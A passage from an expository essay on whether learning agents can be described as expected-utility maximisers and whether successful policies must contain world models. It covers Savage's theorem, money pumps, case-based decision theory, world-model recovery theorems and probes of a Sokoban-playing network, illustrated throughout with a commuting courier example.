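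An agent can avoid these problems by valuing whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares the average reward of different policies in a version of Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. The closed box held 10 or nothing, and the open box held 1. If the predictor is right with probability q, always taking only the closed box earns 10q on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10q. The first is larger when q is above 0.55, and the agent chose accordingly. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. To learn a policy's value from experience, a car would have to drive carefully long enough for other drivers to expect it, and then do the same with a more assertive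 style.

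## Whether such agents can be described as maximising expected utility

After an unlucky start, a learner may turn down a good gamble forever (the hot stove effect), and an economist can still find a utility function that fits everything the learner does. Whether this makes the learner an expected-utility agent depends on whether the description only has to fit past choices or has to predict new ones from what the agent wants and believes.

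### Savage's theorem

People usually justify such descriptions with a theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, whereas an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived only the utilities.

Savage starts with a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true, and a set of consequences. An act is any rule that assigns a consequence to each state. "Take the bridge" is an act that leads to "on time" in the states where the bridge is clear and to "late" in the others. The agent's preferences between acts have to meet these conditions:

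- The agent either prefers one of any two acts or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are also transitive, so if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event happens, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. This is the sure-thing principle.
- The agent ranks consequences in the same order whatever event they come with, unless it treats the event as impossible.
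- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- If the agent prefers f to g, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse the preference.

If there are finitely many consequences, these conditions guarantee a single probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The agent then prefers f to g, or is indifferent, exactly when

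Σ P(f leads to x) · u(x) ≥ Σ P(g leads to x) · u(x)

where each sum runs over the consequences x.

The probabilities come from bets. If the courier would rather win £10 if the ferry sails than win £10 if it doesn't, the theorem assigns a higher probability to the ferry sailing than to it not sailing. Comparisons with finer and finer events turn this ranking into numerical probabilities. The utilities come from gambles. Suppose arriving on time has a utility of 1 and arriving an hour late has a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between arriving ten minutes late for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of being on time and a 40% chance of being an hour late, then arriving ten minutes late has a utility of 0.6.

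Savage's theorem applies only if the courier can rank every act, including one that gets him there on time only on mornings when all the routes are blocked. A learner that caches values has them only for the actions it can take, so it has no preferences about most of these acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can start with beliefs and utilities and work out what an agent should prefer, or start with preferences and derive beliefs and utilities from them. Savage did the latter, and the beliefs and desires derived this way need not be ones the agent actually has. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson acknowledge this in the same encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, but suggest that the best explanation of the preferences would usually be that the agent really has such beliefs and desires. That is a reasonable guess about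 a stranger, but the drifting courier's preferences are better explained by the fact that each punctual morning made him a little more likely to take the bridge.

### The "as if" defence

How an agent reaches its choices may not matter to whether it maximises expected utility. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that expected utility theory specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, given its beliefs and desires, and puts no condition on the process behind the choice. The agent therefore need not list its options at every step, imagine all their outcomes and calculate their expected utilities, as critics often assume. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* similarly treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures.

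Calculating expected utilities can even be a mistake. Suppose the bridge is worth 0.8 to the courier and the tunnel 0.5, and the time lost working this out lowers the value of either by 0.05. Calculating and then taking the bridge is worth 0.75, less than the 0.8 he gets by taking it without calculating. Schwarz concludes that habits, instincts and heuristics may be efficient techniques for maximising expected utility, and that the theory predicts agents should use them.

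This is right about the courier's choice on an ordinary morning. He takes the route that a well-informed calculator would take, but with less computation. We still need to explain how he finds it without calculating. Unlike real people, an ideally rational agent doesn't need to calculate, because it is already certain of everything that follows from its evidence. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, but hardly anyone could give it in time.

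Finding the best act can also take an enormous amount of work. An agent with beliefs about 50 independent yes-or-no matters has to assign probabilities to 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than a quadrillion. Economists have run into the same difficulty, because households in many of their models forecast interest rates by forecasting how every kind of asset is distributed across the population. Moll (2024) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that if the best computers struggle with this problem, it is implausible that someone choosing a mortgage solves it. He suggests reinforcement learning as one possible replacement for the assumption that households do.

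The difficulty remains even if the agent only behaves "as if" it had solved the problem. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) discusses an argument that an agent which always made the maximising choice would have solved the problem in some way, however it worked inside. Bales doesn't think the argument is fatal, since an agent can use a coarser picture of the world or approximate the right answer. The defence then becomes a claim that heuristics come close to maximising in some situations, and one has to find out how close and in which situations.

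### A utility function for anything

There is a cheap way to make the "as if" description fit perfectly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah sets it out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy that picks a definite action a after every possible history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy receives 1 at every step and any departure from it yields less, so the policy maximises U. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Each perfectly maximises its own utility function, though neither seems to have a goal.

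The construction works just as well for an agent whose choices form a cycle. In an example from Bales, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Despite the apparent violation of transitivity, we can describe this person as maximising utility by saying that they value a banana at least a penny more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at least a penny more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at least a penny more than a carrot at time 3.

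Such a utility function predicts nothing because it is just a copy of the policy. To predict whether the courier will take the tunnel on a morning when the ferry doesn't sail, one would need the utility of taking it that morning, and assigning that utility requires already knowing what he does.

The same problem threatens Schwarz's suggestion that people may put some value on acting from habit, which would help a habit to maximise their utility. If that value is modest and fixed in advance, the suggestion can be tested, because a large enough change in the traffic should outweigh the value and lead the courier to switch routes. But if an observer increases the value whenever the courier sticks to a bad route, the courier's utility function becomes the same as Shah's.

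### Three gates

The obvious remedy is to assign utilities only to outcomes, such as arriving on time or eating a pellet, and not to the acts that produce them. Bales points out that beliefs need restricting too. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for pellets it no longer wants could still be maximising utility over outcomes if we assume it believes the lever will produce something nicer today. So its beliefs must be stable, changing only when it gets relevant evidence.

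With both restrictions, the description can fail. Suppose the depot has three gates, each leading to two of three routes, and a route is equally punctual whichever gate the courier leaves by. He caches a separate value for each route at each gate. After some months, the values are

| Gate | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| North | bridge, 0.75 | tunnel, 0.65 |
| East | tunnel, 0.75 | ferry, 0.65 |
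| West | ferry, 0.75 | bridge, 0.65 |

He takes the route with the higher value at each gate, but no utilities for "on time" and "late" would make these choices maximise expected utility. If he would rather be on time than late, his choices require b > t, t > f and f > b, where b, t and f are his supposed beliefs about the chance of being on time by bridge, tunnel and ferry. These inequalities can't all hold. If he would rather be late, all three reverse, which is also impossible.

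Nothing has gone wrong with his learning. If the three routes are equally punctual, luck determines which value is higher at each gate. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so at any given time about a quarter of such couriers would have a cycle.

Someone could still say that he holds different beliefs about the same bridge at different gates, which is close to what the table contains for a learner that treats the gates as unrelated situations. But this description has as many adjustable beliefs as the table has entries, and it no longer allows the kind of prediction that was the point of attributing beliefs to him. If his beliefs were the same at every gate, an observer who saw him choose the bridge over the tunnel and the tunnel over the ferry could predict that he would choose the bridge over the ferry.

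### Whether losses would force agents into line

According to a well-known argument, capable agents will not have preferences like these, because others could exploit them. Suppose the courier's preferences carry over to tickets. He would pay a penny to swap a tunnel ticket for a bridge ticket, another to swap the bridge ticket for a ferry ticket, and a third to swap the ferry ticket for a tunnel ticket. He would then be back to a tunnel ticket and three pence poorer. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

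Bales examines a version of the argument that concerns future AI systems as capable as humans and draws on work by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It uses a theorem with four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence (a close relative of the sure-thing principle) and continuity. Bales rejects all three of the argument's premises: that anyone could exploit an agent that broke one of these conditions, that highly capable systems will not be exploitable, and that knowing these systems maximise expected utility would help people predict them.

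The first fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Continuity rules out an agent that likes A best and C least but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk was 10%, 1% or 0.01%. The penny reduces its risk of C each time, so the agent faces no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may be strange. A system that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad could reasonably behave this way.

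Bales disputes the second premise, arguing that complete protection is less useful and more demanding than it seems. A cycle in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if someone discovers it, wants to exploit it and can supply the goods. Fraudsters and better-informed traders can still take money from an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, so the agent might benefit more from learning about the stock market than from working on consistency. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's preferences are transitive. Humans also seem to break the conditions more than many other animals do, perhaps because finer distinctions leave more room for inconsistency.

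The third premise fails because of the trivial utility function. Bales thinks the risk of exploitation may still push agents some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often.

That seems right for model-free learners. A trader could take some pennies from the courier, but probably not for ever. If the courier learns a value for each swap as a Q-learner would, and the lost penny counts as a negative reward, he will come to value swapping less than keeping his ticket, because a swap costs money and makes him no more punctual. He will then stop swapping without ever noticing that his preferences were circular.

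### What more experience can do

The convergence theorem for Q-learning extends this point to everything the agent does repeatedly. When the theorem's conditions hold, the courier eventually ranks the three gates correctly, apart from ties. He can then act exactly like an agent that knew all the probabilities and maximised its expected discounted reward. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, rely on a similar result for the agents in their economic model.

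This is the best case for the "as if" description. If punctuality is the reward, the description assigns utilities to punctuality and uses the true probabilities. It then predicts what the courier will do at every gate, so it is not vacuous.

That claim applies only at the end of learning, though, and a real agent may spend most of its life before that point. A courier who averages all his past trips is slow to notice that a closed lane has made the tunnel the better route. If he has heard about the lane on the radio and wants to be on time, no reasonable combination of beliefs and outcome utilities fits his choices in the meantime. Under other learning rules, he may never reach that point. The Cross rule, for example, can leave him permanently choosing the worse route.

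The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent keeps visiting. Bales notes that developers build an AI system's abilities in a training environment, so one might expect it to approximate an expected-utility agent in similar environments. But even perfect performance in training can fit several utility functions. In CoinRun, a utility function that counts coins fits the agents' training behaviour as well as one that counts end walls.

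### Goals and flaws in pursuing them

In 2018, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to settle such questions if the agent may be imperfect at pursuing its goals.

They split the agent into two parts. A function R scores outcomes according to the agent's goals, and a planner p turns those goals into a policy π, so that

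p(R) = π

An observer can see only π. For any goals whatever, some planner produces that policy, since one possible planner ignores the goals and outputs π regardless. The courier's trips over the bridge therefore fit each of these descriptions:

- He wants to be on time, and he chooses well.
- He wants to be late, and he reliably picks the route that is worst for that purpose.
- He wants nothing, and he takes the bridge.

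Most people would find the first the most natural. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify that choice. The description with no goals is barely longer than the policy itself, and so is one in which the agent's only goal is to do what the policy does. A realistic account of a person's goals and the biases and lapses that get in their way is likely to be much longer.

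An observer has to assume something about an agent in advance to distinguish its goals from its flaws in pursuing them. Experimenters who call an overtrained rat's lever pressing a habit assume that the rat no longer wants the pellets. That is very plausible for a rat that fell ill after eating them, but less so for a person who has just filled up on a snack. The pressing looks the same whether or not the agent still wants the food, so the assumption determines whether it counts as failing or succeeding to pursue a goal. Knowing how the agent learned, or what it stores, can support such an assumption where more observations of the same kind cannot.

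### Models that start from experience

Some theorists have replaced Savage's states and probabilities with things that an agent could plausibly get from experience. In the 1990s, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed case-based decision theory for people who cannot list the possible states of the world. The agent remembers past cases, each made up of a problem q, the act a it chose and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, it scores each act by

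U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent chose a, and s(p, q) measures how similar the old problem is to the new one. An act it has never tried scores 0.

Suppose arriving on time has a utility of 1 and arriving late has −1. The courier remembers ten ordinary mornings on the bridge, eight of them punctual, and ten in the tunnel, five of them punctual. He also remembers one morning when the ferry didn't sail and he took the tunnel and arrived on time. Ordinary mornings have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0.1 to mornings without a ferry. The scores are

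- ordinary morning, bridge: 8 − 2 = 6
- ordinary morning, tunnel: 5 − 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- morning without a ferry, bridge: 0.1 × 6 = 0.6
- morning without a ferry, tunnel: 0.1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

So after a single good experience, he switches to the tunnel when there is no ferry, without knowing anything about lorries. He only needs a sense of which mornings are alike, though the theory does not explain where that sense comes from.

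Because the sum contains no probabilities, the courier can be content with a mediocre route. As long as the bridge's results add up to more than 0, he prefers it to any route he has never tried. Zero is therefore his aspiration level, and he starts looking for another route when the total falls below it. Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a version that averages the results. If all the remembered mornings are equally similar, the bridge then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is its expected utility with past frequencies as the probabilities.

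A case-based agent would also respond to devaluation. Its memory records that pressing the lever produced pellets, so when the utility of pellets drops to 0, the score of pressing the lever drops to 0 at once. But this record of what followed each action can serve as a small world model, so the agent is not purely model-free.

Ilut and Valchev keep probabilities but change what they are about. Their agent has beliefs about how much each action is worth in each situation. It starts with a best guess for every action's value, a variance that measures how unsure it is of each guess, and covariances that measure how far one value is a guide to another. After each experience, it revises its estimates:

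Q̂(a, s) ← Q̂(a, s) + α(a, s) · [u + βQ̂(next) − Q̂(last)]

The bracket is a prediction error like the one in Q-learning. In it, u is the utility just received, β discounts the future, "last" is the action the agent just tried, and "next" is the action that looks best in the new situation. Unlike in Q-learning, the agent calculates α from its own uncertainty, and α can be above zero for actions the agent didn't take.

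In a simplified version for a single trip, suppose the courier's estimate for the bridge is 0.5 with a variance of 0.04, and luck adds a variance of 0.16 to each morning's result. The step size is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, so one punctual trip raises the estimate to 0.6. As he becomes more certain, the next two step sizes fall to 0.17 and 0.14. If he is equally unsure about a second bridge nearby, and thinks the two bridges' values have a correlation of 0.5, that first punctual trip also raises the second bridge's estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, although he has never driven over it.

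The model also explains a pattern of choices that fits badly with Savage's theorem. An expected-utility agent that prefers the bridge takes it every time, but the courier takes it on nine mornings in ten. Economists usually explain such behaviour by adding random shocks to the utilities. In Ilut and Valchev's model, the agent has to vary its choices while it is unsure which action is best, which leads to the softmax rule with a temperature that depends on its uncertainty. The agent can also reason about the values directly, but this takes mental effort. If reasoning took no effort, the agent would behave like the fully rational textbook agent.

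This proposal comes closest to describing the courier as having beliefs and maximising expected utility. But his beliefs would be about the value of turning at the gate, not about arriving on time. If punctuality stopped mattering to him, these beliefs would not change until he drove again or stopped to think. The model also requires him to track variances and covariances, which is far more than a single cached value.

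### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that expected utility theory works well for one-off choices from a fixed list, but much less well for agents that make a series of choices while still learning. He thinks one reason is that the theory treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, although agents build both from the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. Another is that agents often act on heuristics they have learned by trial and error, before they have a clear idea why those heuristics work. Ngo thinks that model-free reinforcement learning describes this process better, but that its theory is still too general to provide what expected utility theory lacks.

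The courier's cached value is a good example of what he has in mind, because it merges the chance of being on time with what being on time is worth. The objection applies when someone uses expected utility theory to explain how an agent reached its choice, or to predict what it will do next. It doesn't apply to Schwarz's defence, which uses the theory only to assess choices.

Ngo prefers to describe an agent as a coalition of parts that compete and cooperate. Expected-utility theory handles such coalitions awkwardly. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and merge into one agent whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is larger, the merged agent gives her all the cake. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided. Whatever the weights, it can't strictly prefer a fair coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. A rat with habitual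 and goal-directed systems is a sort of coalition, although in Daw, Niv and Dayan's account the two systems don't compete over goals.

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo also proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which represent how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world model represents how it is. A utility function must score every possible world, but an architect may have a detailed idea of how a great cathedral's parts should fit together, and keep working towards it, without being able to say how to trade a chance of one imperfect cathedral against a chance of another. Ngo calls the proposal inchoate. It fits the architect better than the drifting courier, whose cached value for the bridge doesn't represent arriving on time.

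## When a successful policy must contain a model of the world

Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Those beliefs only have to fit the agent's choices, so they can be wildly wrong about the world. An agent that succeeds at many different tasks has less room for such errors. Suppose a courier can arrive on time, arrive late on purpose, or arrive on time on most days but not all, and does each about as reliably as anyone could. His choices must somehow reflect how often each route gets him there on time.

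*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem. An observer who knows only what such an agent would do to pursue each goal can work out the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one situation leads to each possible next one. These probabilities are a world model, since anyone who has them can predict what follows each action.

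The theorem bears on an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Those who disagreed often cited the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem only shows that certain controllers have a deterministic policy, which might be to take the same action in every situation.

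### Reading a probability off a choice

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and actions, and that its probabilities stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

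The failure rate d is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The theorem applies to any agent that meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, however it learned and whether or not its preferences are consistent.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often the bridge is punctual. She gives the courier a goal that covers his next ten bridge trips and has two alternatives. He can sound his horn and then be on time on at most k of the trips, or flash his lights and then be on time on more than k. His first action commits him to one or the other. If the bridge is punctual 80% of the time, his chances are

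| k | Horn: at most k on time | Lights: more than k on time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% |
| 7 | 32% | 68% |
| 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 9 | 89% | 11% |

A courier who always picks the better alternative flashes his lights when k is 7 or less and sounds his horn when k is 8 or more. The observer estimates the bridge's punctuality by dividing the switching point by the number of trips, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. She needs to see only his first action, not the trips themselves. Her estimate is rough, since he would also switch at 8 if the true figure were anywhere between about 74% and 84%, but more trips would narrow the range.

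A courier with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because flashing his lights when k is 8 would give him only a 38% chance, and he needs at least 56%. With a failure rate of 0.5, that choice would be good enough, and he could switch at 9, in which case the observer would estimate 0.9.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

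|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

Each trip takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one more, so a depth of 51 allows 25 trips. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Increasing the depth to 201 halves this bound.

The bound also applies to agents that perform badly. At a depth of 451, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 still reveals the probability to within 0.105. Unless k is close to the true average, one of the two alternatives is almost certain to fail over hundreds of trips, and even a careless agent has to avoid that one.

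Rare events are an exception. If the bridge closes on one day in a hundred, the error bound at a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability of a closure. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating closures as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked fairly well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

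However, these agents were model-based: each built a model from its experience and planned with it, although the procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it provides no evidence about agents trained without one. For the most experienced agents, raising the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031, presumably because the remaining error came from mistakes in the agents' own models.

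Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is unavoidable for a large class of agents. A deterministic policy that depends only on the present situation and the goal, and is not optimal, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. The paper proposes testing one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. A courier might pass the test for the bridge and fail it for the ring road. His choices would then reveal how reliably the bridge gets him there on time, but not how reliably the ring road does. The test also needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can be used to audit an agent in a familiar environment but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

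### Short-sighted agents and agents with one task

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method could do better from the agent's choices alone. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal it can achieve in its next step, its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

Suppose the observer can only ask the courier to be on time today or to be late today. He takes the bridge when she wants him on time and the tunnel when she wants him late. These choices are correct if the bridge gets him there on time on 80% of days and the tunnel on 50%, and equally correct if the figures are 8% and 5%. He could choose correctly using only a short list of which route suits which request, so he doesn't need a model, though he might have one.

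The drifting courier has only one goal, to be on time. The theorem doesn't apply to him, however long his trips are, because the proof depends on how an agent responds to different goals. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much an agent trained on a single task has to know about its environment.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give a partial answer. They consider an observer who initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. In an environment with n situations and m actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

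With three situations and two actions, for example, there are 2³ = 8 policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions in any one situation changes which policy is best, so each policy is best in an eighth of the possible environments. Learning which one is best rules out the other seven-eighths, which gives 3 bits of information. For an environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used, the optimal policy gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full model of that environment contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy for a single task reveals very little of it.

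Even those 46 bits are available only to an observer who knows that the policy is optimal. Someone who sees the courier take the bridge every day can't assume that it is, because the Cross rule sometimes commits a learner to the worse route.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

Many learners choose partly at random, and most cannot observe everything relevant to their task. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

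For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. The chances of the two alternatives the observer offers always add up to 1, so a courier who tosses a coin between them and then does his best will succeed half the time, even if he knows nothing about the bridge. That is at least half of the best possible chance. With a failure rate below 0.5, he has to choose the better alternative more often than the other whenever their chances differ enough, and the observer can look for the point at which his preference switches. The estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent, but the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

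Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. The observer could offer the courier a choice between one late trip and a run of punctual ones. With a punctuality of 80%, the probability is 0.2 for a late trip, 0.21 for seven punctual trips in a row, and 0.17 for eight. If the courier chooses perfectly, and picks a run of seven over a late trip but not a run of eight, the observer can infer that the bridge's punctuality is between about 79.7% and 81.2%.

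The result for agents with limited sight is stranger, because it holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real situations, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. There is also no deadline, so after the opening signal the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required trips, and it needs knowledge only for its first choice. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

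### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can also look for a model inside an agent instead of inferring one from its success. The best-studied case is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied DRC, a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Bush's team trained the network for 250 million steps with a model-free method, and no part of it was designed to predict what a move would do. DRC networks solve more levels when given extra time before the first move, which looks like planning, though a complicated set of heuristics might produce the same effect.

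Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the network would represent two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict such facts from a network's internal activity. A probe given only the activity at one square predicted these future events far better than a probe given the contents of that square on the board. The information was therefore already in the network's activity rather than computed by the probe.

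Together, the readings for all the squares form a map of intended routes. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, the maps predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

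A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The network solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases when the route was the player's and 56% to 81% when it was a box's, depending on which layer they altered. Patterns from untrained probes worked much less often, in about 30% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to push it off the short route.

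Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network had an internal plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also paced in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how such a plan forms. Some of the network's weights extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, so they encode how a push changes a box's position. Walls produce negative signals that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps. Wiping the stored activity in the 59 channels that carry routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

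This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that predicts the results of its actions. "Model-free" describes how reward changes the network, not what the network learns to contain. A Q-learner with a table can't store a plan, but a large network can, and planning is useful when it faces thousands of different levels. Sokoban may be an especially favourable case, though, because DRC's memory is laid out as a grid like the board and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a second game, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

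### Recoverable information and belief

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), one of several works that build on these results, cites the theorem, with its formal assumptions, in concluding that world models are a cornerstone of intelligence. Whether an agent with such a model believes what the model contains depends partly on what counts as having a world model. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still loosely defined and that people sometimes apply it to policies themselves.

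Suppose a courier carries a book that lists the right first action for every offer the observer could make. He looks up "at most 7 or more than 7" and flashes his lights, then looks up "at most 8 or more than 8" and sounds his horn. The observer can work out the 80% figure from his choices, but the figure isn't written in the book, and the courier never calculates it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model. They say it doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

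Still, the courier with the book is much closer to having a belief than the drifting courier. The drifting courier does not have a belief even on the undemanding account associated with Stalnaker, because he would take the bridge even when he wanted to be late. The courier with the book can be late on purpose, and if the book lists a bet on his punctuality, he can pick the better side. An agent that satisfies the theorem therefore has much of what that account requires.

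If a courier who relies on separate entries hears on the radio that a lane on the bridge has closed, he has to correct every entry about the bridge one by one. A courier who consults a single stored figure can change it once, and all his choices will change with it. Testing whether an agent consults a model in this way requires altering what it has learned and seeing how far the effects spread. The interventions on the Sokoban network did something similar, since changing a few squares led the network to form a different plan and carry it out. Such interventions are better evidence that an agent consults its model than any number of correct choices.

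A policy can contain a model of the world without being able to report it. Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan with probes, but the network outputs only a move and an estimate of future reward, so it cannot describe the plan. A language model can describe itself in words, though its description may not be accurate.

Even a complete set of transition probabilities need not explain anything. Suppose the lorries and the tunnel queue always appear together. The probabilities are the same whether the lorries cause the queue or something else causes both, so a courier can reach every goal without knowing which is true. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment, but not to pursue new goals in the old one. If the city banned lorries from the tunnel, the courier would need to know whether they had caused the queue to predict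 whether it would clear.

### Intention without prediction

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that model-free agents can have intentions. People often say that someone intended a result only if they expected it, which would seem to rule out such agents. The question matters in practice because the law defines some wrongs, such as fraud, partly by intent, and those laws may be impossible to apply to an algorithm that can't intend anything.

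Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan. Ashton and Franklin suggest one could say that an agent wants a result if it receives reward for it. If training made an action more likely because it tended to produce the result, one could say that the agent believes in the action and acts on that belief. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free agent can't tell whether its action will lead to the result.

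That doubt seems right in the case of the drifting courier. The claim about wanting is also doubtful, since the reward that shapes a habit need not be what the agent wants.

Ashton and Franklin therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, under which a person intends an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. They propose a version based on disappointment for agents that estimate future reward. The actor-critic courier comes close to passing, since arriving late gives him a negative prediction error. But he could have the same error if he arrived on time and fog spoiled a view he found rewarding, so the error can't show that he intended to be punctual. A courier who stores only a probability has no expected reward to compare with the outcome, and an agent whose training has ended may no longer compute errors.

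The case for intentional action without a model is stronger when it appeals to habit. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson have held that people can act intentionally without deliberating each time. Markus Schlosser adds that the person must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A courier who once decided to be punctual and now turns towards the bridge without thinking meets that condition, but an agent that has only ever learned from reward does not.

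Ashton and Franklin conclude, more modestly, that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. Training records can show that an action spread because it produced a certain result, even if nothing in the agent represents that result. They also conclude that such an agent can't explain its own actions, because an explanation requires a model of the world. An observer would therefore have to do most of the explaining. The observer could use the records to work out what the bridge habit was good for, much as a species' history can be used to work out what a wing is good for, but the records would not show that the courier had that benefit in mind.

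## What language models learn from reward and what they can report about it

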